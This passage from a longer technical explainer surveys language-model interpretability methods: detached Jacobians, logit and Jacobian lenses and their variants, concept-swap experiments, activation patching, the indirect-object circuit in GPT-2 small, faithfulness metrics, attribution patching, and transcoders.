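| Swish activation | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation | Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx | Swish(Wx) |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · W_V x | The softmax weights |

W, Z and W_V are weight matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An attention head uses the vectors in Q and K, each of length d, to compute how much weight each position gets. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

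Golden instructs the software to treat the parts in the last column as constants when it computes derivatives. The model itself runs as before and gives the same output. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, consists of one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and

y* = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ(x*) x*ᵢ

Here x*ᵢ is the vector that represents token i at the start of the network, and y* is the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion parameters, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072.

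Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, which is consistent with rounding being its only source. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not come close to reproducing the output.

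A few directions also account for most of each matrix's effect. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 when a matrix has a single active direction. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden also translated the leading directions for the bridge prompt into words, which included "first" and "most", the word Llama predicted, on the output side and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side.

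### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

The function f(x) = x² shows what we lose by freezing. If we write it as x · x and freeze one factor at x = 3, we get the map 3x.

| | At x = 3 | At x = 3.1 | At x = 4 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function, x² | 9 | 9.61 | 16 | 6 |
| Frozen map, 3x | 9 | 9.3 | 12 | 3 |
| First-order Taylor expansion, 6x − 9 | 9 | 9.6 | 15 | 6 |
| Slope times input, 6x | 18 | 18.6 | 24 | 6 |

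The frozen map is exact at 3, but it gives half the true rate of change there, so its predictions are wrong for even the smallest change in x. The Taylor expansion is also exact at 3 and much more accurate nearby, but it includes the constant −9, so it is not just a number times the input. By the product rule, the derivative of A(x) · x has one part from the change in x and another from the resulting change in A, and freezing A discards the second part.

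In a language model the discarded part can be large. Doubling a vector does not change its normalised version, but the frozen normalisation step would double its output. Replacing a word in the prompt may cause attention heads to move their weight to other words, but the frozen map keeps the old weights. Golden says that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and that it is extremely different a short distance away. Golden thinks this matters less for language models because their inputs are always actual tokens, so nobody needs to explore the space between them. But people who explain a prediction often want to know what would have happened with a different word, and for that they would have to run the model again and compute new matrices.

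Reconstructing a single output exactly is also easy. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, however the network computed y. Golden's matrices contain more information than this one because they are products of the network's own weights, gates and attention patterns. They correctly predict the output under an unusual intervention that changes the token vectors but holds every frozen quantity at its recorded value. In the x² example, changing one factor to 4 while keeping the other at 3 gives 12.

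In a pilot test, Golden also applied the matrix from one prompt to other prompts. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's processing of unrelated phrases. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. The matrix evidently carries some content between prompts. But Golden gives only three examples, and pushing a model towards a topic is much easier than predicting its output.

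### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

If every prompt needs its own matrices, it is hard to say what an internal vector means in general. Methods called lenses instead apply a fixed rule to the residual stream at each layer and return a ranked list of words.

The logit lens is the simplest of these linear maps. A language model ends by multiplying its final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well in late layers. In earlier layers, the same concept may have a different direction, and the highest-scoring tokens are often fragments of words.

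Gurnee and colleagues correct for the change of direction by using derivatives. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the final vector at position t′, which is either t or a later position. If someone adds a small vector δ to h_ℓ,t, the final vector at t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and the matrix in brackets is different for every prompt and pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

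J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix to an activation h at layer ℓ and then lets the model's own final steps produce the word scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is the direction in the residual stream that, on average, most raises that token's score at the current position or later. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts because the Jacobian on one prompt combines a general tendency to produce a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept, and they wanted only the general tendency.

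Calculus justifies only part of this recipe. J_ℓ describes the effect of a small change δ, but the readout multiplies J_ℓ by the entire activation, which is not small. Only experiments can show whether the resulting words correspond to anything the network uses.

One such experiment, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's final prediction. One question had Mars as its unstated intermediate step and red as its answer. The J-lens's top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the way through, but found "Mars" and "red" in later layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the steps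 more reliably than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions.

The J-lens was nevertheless the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage. The tuned lens best matches the model's output because it is trained to, and it can do so by predicting the answer from early clues and skipping the steps in between. To find out which lens vectors the network uses, one has to change them.

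### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues took the lens vectors of two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and found the combination of the two that best fit the activation. They then swapped the two coefficients and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model normally answers 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". After the swap at all token positions, it answered 6.

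They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer appropriate to the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance, since the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, but the lens vector still failed to have the predicted effect in 46% of trials on Haiku and 30% on the other two models.

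In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the network uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether the network uses the same vector for a concept across different questions. If so, replacing "France" with "China" should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. They tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, in 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps failed more often where the lens had found little of the original concept.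 Either the network does its small-number arithmetic elsewhere, or its directions for small numbers differ from the lens vectors.

A concept's full representation is much larger than its lens vector, so Gurnee and colleagues also estimated it without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, subtracted the average over all concepts, and split the result into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%. These swaps are better evidence than a readable list of words, because they show that the lens directions carry most of the causal effect on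 this kind of question.

The sequence was cleaner for arithmetic. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. In the lens readout, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Transplanting activations from other runs showed the same order.

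### Words that appear without being used, and the reverse

In the same study, a readout would sometimes mislead someone who took it for an explanation of the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and swapped the lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often in this task as in the others, but here the swap had no effect.

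Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters it has used. In 11 such passages, the model broke the lines in roughly the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model for the count instead, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks.

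Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, and they admit that they cannot predict in advance which of the two a new task will involve. They also list limitations of the lens itself:

- It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all.
- It returns a collection of words without their relations. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not say how the network connects them.
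- Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and nobody has measured systematically how often this happens.
- In roughly the first third of the network the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing the lens is meant to find, or the averaged Jacobian fails there.

For these reasons they do not claim that monitoring the lens would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

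### What an average leaves out

The function x² also shows how averaging can introduce error. Its slope is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1, so the average slope over these two inputs is zero. A lens built from that average would assign x no effect, although the output responds to x at both inputs. An average can also be wrong when the slopes don't cancel. The average slope over x = 1 and x = 3 is 4, but the true slopes are 2 and 6.

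A language model could have the same problem wherever context reverses the effect of a concept. Suppose that activity along some direction makes "yes" more likely after a plain question and less likely after a negated one. If both types of question are equally common and the effects are equally strong, the averaged Jacobian will show no connection between that direction and "yes". Gurnee and colleagues discard such context-dependent effects on purpose. A readout therefore shows which words an activation tends to promote across many texts, but we need the swap experiments to find out what the activation does in a particular text.

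The average is fairly stable. The J-lens outperformed the logit and tuned lenses with as few as ten prompts, and using 1,000 improved it only modestly. Replacing the mean with the median, or holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, made little difference to how often the lens found intermediate steps, though fixing the attention patterns could increase the causal effect of the lens vectors. These checks show that the choice of prompts hardly matters for the benchmark, but an average can stabilize after a few prompts without describing any individual prompt well.

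### Why the approximation works at all

Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the study's main scientific claim, that the network stores intermediate variables in a kind of working memory, and treats the J-lens as a crude way of reading that memory.

The argument is that a model solving a problem in several steps has to pass intermediate results from layer to layer, and the residual stream is the only route. If many parts of the network produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to use one direction for that concept. One common use of a concept is to output the corresponding word. Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The network retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before anything in the sentence indicates sport, and uses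 it several tokens later. The derivative of the later score of "basketball" with respect to the activation at "Jordan" should therefore point roughly along the network's own direction for basketball. This also explains why including later positions improves the lens.

Nanda has a similar explanation for the failure of the tuned lens. Regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the end of the network, including what later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, too small to trigger new nonlinear processing, so it stays closer to what the activation currently contains. Considering only small changes is useful here, although it limits how well a Taylor expansion predicts the effects of large ones.

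The network's concepts may still not match its vocabulary. Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token, such as the number twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. It may also miss concepts that only one part of the network passes to one other part, since these don't require a shared direction. The lens should also produce false positives, because averaging over ordinary text gives a noisy estimate even of directions that exist.

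Such errors matter more when researchers intervene on activations than when they only read them. Suppose the lens vector for a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the network's true direction. Removing the activation's component along the lens vector removes only 49% of the concept, and it also shifts the activation in an unrelated direction by half of the concept's original size. Subtracting enough of the lens vector to remove the whole concept would make the unrelated shift slightly larger than the concept was. An intervention may therefore fail because the vector is inaccurate, or have a dramatic effect because it damaged something else.

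Nanda also distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that connects them. The J-lens finds the variables. In the arithmetic example, it shows that 42 follows 21, but the network could have doubled 21, added it to itself or retrieved the product from a table of memorised results. Swapping the variables can show that later steps depend on them and in what order, but not how the network carries out each step.

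Nanda also worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 prompts to compute the lens. The results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The arithmetic and poetry results did not replicate. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or a weaker model could explain this. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related in this model, so the swap would not have isolated a separate step. The evidence for a sequence of distinct internal steps therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

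Nanda's team found one possible exception to the rule about algorithms. On ambiguous text, such as a pun or the first line of an unannounced poem, the Qwen readout often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The tokens may name a procedure that the model is about to carry out, but Nanda calls the result preliminary and notes that such pushes can simply break a model. He recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

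Results on very small models are worse. *J-Lens* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, and increasing the sample from 30 to 150 sequences did not change this. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly, but in the replication it also did worse on a second measure, where in theory it should have an advantage. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and left open whether small ones have the same structure.

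### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens works backwards from the final layer, so the matrices for early layers pass through the most nonlinear steps. The developers of the R-lens suspected that errors accumulate along the way. In *R-Lens* (2026), they replace the ordinary derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method whose theoretical basis Sixt and Landgraf criticised. *RelP* (2025) had already used such rules to estimate the effects of changing activations inside language models. The R-lens makes three changes to the derivative calculation:

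- It treats the denominator of each normalisation step in the residual stream as a constant.
- It treats the sigmoid factor in the activation function as a constant.
- Where two parts of a gated layer multiply each other, it gives each part half of the derivative.

The first two changes are the same as Golden's, and the third has a similar effect. For example, the ordinary derivative of x² at 3 is 6 because it counts both factors. Halving it gives 3, the slope of the frozen map, in which one factor is held fixed. The R-lens thus uses a wrong local slope at these steps to account for the size of the output. It leaves attention unchanged, so it does not reconstruct the whole model exactly. According to the accompanying release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, both lenses use identical forward runs and 25 prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new rules.

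The developers tested whether known intermediate concepts appeared among the top ten words, using two-step questions, multilingual prompts, misspellings, rhymes and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. Averaged over layers, the R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

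| Token in the prompt | Concept | First layer, R-lens | First layer, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | against | 4 | Never |

These results indicate that at least part of the noise in early J-lens readouts comes from the lens. They do not show what the early layers use the concepts for, because "Japan" could appear at "sushi" as a mere association, whatever the question turns out to be. The developers therefore also removed the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens directions, except on two smaller models when the developers removed directions only from the first half of the layers.

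In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text produce very noisy derivatives, and the J-lens weights them the same as all others. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate variables more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

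Clustering removes noise, but the J++ lens still produces a single linear map per layer. For the function x², a cluster of inputs near 1 would have a slope close to 2 and a cluster near −1 would have a slope close to −2, so no weighted combination of the two slopes could be right for both clusters.

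## Circuits found by changing internal values

Activation patching copies a whole internal value from one run of a network into another and records how the output changes. Researchers use it to search for the circuits behind particular behaviours. The lens experiments changed an activation along the directions of two chosen words, but patching requires no choice of directions and no derivatives.

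### Activation patching and ablation

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out whether a particular attention head contributes to this, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and measure its preference for "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
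2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt with "Sally" in place of the second "John", and store the head's output. The model now has little reason to prefer either name.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the stored value, and let the later layers recompute.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching component n as

I(n) = L(M(x) with n set to n(x′)) − L(M(x))

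where M is the model, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt and L the chosen measure.

A researcher can also run the corrupted prompt and insert a clean value. Overwriting a clean value tests necessity, meaning whether the output depends on the component. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether the component can bring the output back by itself. Together, these tests distinguish AND from OR, which had identical SHAP values:

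| Function | Change x₁ to 0 at (1, 1) | Change x₁ to 1 at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Under AND, x₁ is necessary but not sufficient. Under OR, either input is sufficient, so when both are on, overwriting one leaves the output unchanged. Someone who only overwrites clean values, one at a time, would therefore conclude that neither input of an OR matters.

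Patching is a form of ablation, which means replacing a value to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation sets the value to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, as above. The last two remove only information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt calls for a name, for example, the model still receives the information that a name comes next.

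### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the entire circuit behind the "Mary" prediction in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

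They worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that affect the logit difference directly and then the heads that affect those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Its main route has three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has already occurred.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and turn later heads' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject).
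3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues also checked the heads' roles separately. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation to everything outside it, replacing activations with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The remaining logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned her again raised the share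 of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

However, when they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name. These backup heads make the network resemble a logical OR, in which either set of heads can copy the name, so removing the name movers greatly understates how much the model normally uses them.

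Wang and colleagues therefore introduced a further test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. So the circuit reproduces normal performance fairly well, but not the effects of some interventions on its own parts.

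### Scoring and selecting a circuit

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so later researchers automated the search. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. All nodes share the residual stream, so each node has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test a circuit by sending clean values along its edges and corrupted values along all the others. They then compute

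faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. If b is 3.5, b′ is 0.5 and m is 3.05, the score is 0.85. A circuit that does no better than the corrupted model scores 0, and scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

This score measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers corrupt its edges and leave the rest clean, which should destroy the behaviour. A circuit should also be small, since the whole model trivially passes both tests.

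ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works back from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the output changes by less than a set amount. Hanna and colleagues score all the edges first, then build the circuit greedily from high-scoring ones, aiming for 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same 0.85 threshold to choose circuits in four models. This threshold is a convention, and a circuit that just meets it leaves 15% of the measured effect unexplained.

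### Attribution patching

Patching every component requires a separate run for each. By Kramár and colleagues' count, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The estimate is the change in the activation times the gradient on the clean prompt. It can be badly wrong where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the output is the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the patch moves z from 8 to −8. The output falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a change of about −1.0. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so the estimate is −16 × 0.000335, or about −0.005. The same error can occur in attention, because softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one position's score varies.

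The table applies some proposed remedies to this example.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −0.999 |
| Attribution patching | −0.005 |
| AtP*, which recomputes the sigmoid | −0.999 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.95 |
| Second-order Taylor expansion | −0.05 |
| Second-order expansion in five steps | −0.95 |

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly when a patch changes what a head attends to, and linearises only the computation after them. The table's example has no later computation, so the result is exact. AtP* also addresses cancellation. If a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the decrease by 10% would shrink the estimated total to 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different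 layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results.

Hanna and colleagues use integrated gradients, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this method produced circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Circuits built from actual patches were sometimes even more faithful.

*RelP* replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its estimates correlated with actual patch effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so its estimates omit any effect of changing where a head attends, and it does not solve the sigmoid problem there.

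Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers. To correct for it, they add the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This barely helps at z = 8, because the sigmoid's curvature is tiny there too, but the correction is still eight times as large as the original estimate. They use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate as a warning, and suggest correcting components for which the ratio exceeds 0.3.

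For the five components with the largest true effects, a five-step correction reduced the error of fast estimates on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of all effects. On factual recall in the same model, it reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Fast estimates are therefore best for drawing up a shortlist, which Kramár and colleagues recommend checking with actual patches.

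### How the score depends on the test

Actual patches remove the approximation error, but the researcher still has to choose what to patch and what to put in its place. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They also retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised its score substantially, while replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the positions the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Edge ablation at the specified positions best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

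A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing or average the ratios afterwards. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 80%, whereas averaging the two ratios gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by averaging ratios. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages ratios, so its 85% is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%.

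Some of these differences arise because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Both results are correct, so a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation. Current software still leaves this choice open. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines faithfulness with zero, mean or resampled values.

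Averages also hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and compared the circuit's output with the model's on all million pairs. It used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
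|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely output matched the model's. For the indirect-object circuit, this test was harsher than the original because the corrupted prompts could also change the place and the object, and the divergence covered the whole vocabulary instead of two names, but the prompts were still ordinary examples of the task.

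### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers now compare discovery methods on shared benchmarks. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at several sizes and scores the method by the area under the resulting curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB.

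A method with a good average score on a benchmark can still find a poor circuit for a particular set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on variants of the indirect-object task in GPT-2. A circuit found by attribution patching on prompts with one order of names scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. Many scores for other variants, such as passive sentences, were also near or below zero.

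In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a task has a single circuit. They used a copying task, in which the prompt repeats an earlier sequence and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a mixed sample, and ran ACDC on three separate datasets for each of the five groups. Doing this for five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits.

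In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the data used for another extraction, average accuracy stayed within 2% of its original level in every model. Edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

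The circuits were not arbitrary, since removing one reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's performance. ACDC plausibly finds a shared mechanism along with some interchangeable connections, so a single run cannot tell the two apart. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks had already found many valid circuits for one function. The larger study mainly covers one copying task, though a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

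Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient, because it keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including ones the search rejected. Testing the connections common to all five conditions this way raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The ranking of methods also changed with the test. A version of integrated gradients has the best average on MIB, but in the four larger Pythia models its circuits gave the correct answer on only 2–15% of copying prompts, compared with 88–96% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

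### States the network does not normally reach

Changing an internal value and recomputing the rest of the network shows how the output responds to a finite change. A gradient cannot show this. In the sigmoid example, the gradient is nearly zero even though the patch reverses the output. But the result of a patch is specific to the prompt and replacement value used, and the patched state may be one that no prompt would produce.

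Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, can disrupt the network even if the component has nothing to do with the task, because later layers may rely on its average output. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits with zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell nearly to zero.

Resampled values come from real runs, but they can insert unwanted information. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit that predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it.

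Combining values from two runs can also create a state that occurs in neither. Suppose two neurons h₁ and h₂ both equal the input x, and the output is h₁ + 10 · ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The neurons are equal on every ordinary input, so the second term is zero and the output is x. If we copy h₂ from a run with x = 0 into a run with x = 1, the output jumps from 1 to 11. The patch shows that the output can depend on h₂. But the size of the jump does not measure what h₂ contributes on ordinary inputs, because the ReLU term that causes it is zero on all of them.

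## Substitute models: transcoders and attribution graphs

Activation patching can show that an MLP matters to a behaviour without showing what its thousands of neurons do. These neurons are hard to label individually because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Researchers at Anthropic therefore train a larger model, whose parts are easier to label, to imitate the MLPs, and trace the computation through this substitute.

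### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector and reconstructs it as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The features describe what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it.

A transcoder also uses a few features at a time, but it receives an MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

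z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The list z(x) holds the activations of the features, which greatly outnumber the entries of x. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, that determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

The first term is the error of the imitation. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any token.

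Transcoders make connections between layers easy to calculate. When feature i has activation zᵢ, it adds zᵢ times its decoder vector dᵢ to the residual stream. This changes the input to a later feature j, with encoder vector eⱼ, by zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ). The dot product is the same for every prompt, so only zᵢ varies. Between features of two sparse autoencoders, the connection would run through the MLP itself, so its strength would depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues could guess what a feature of GPT-2 small responded to without looking at any text. They multiplied its encoder vector by the model's vector for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens were surname endings such as "kowski" and "zyk".

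### Building an attribution graph

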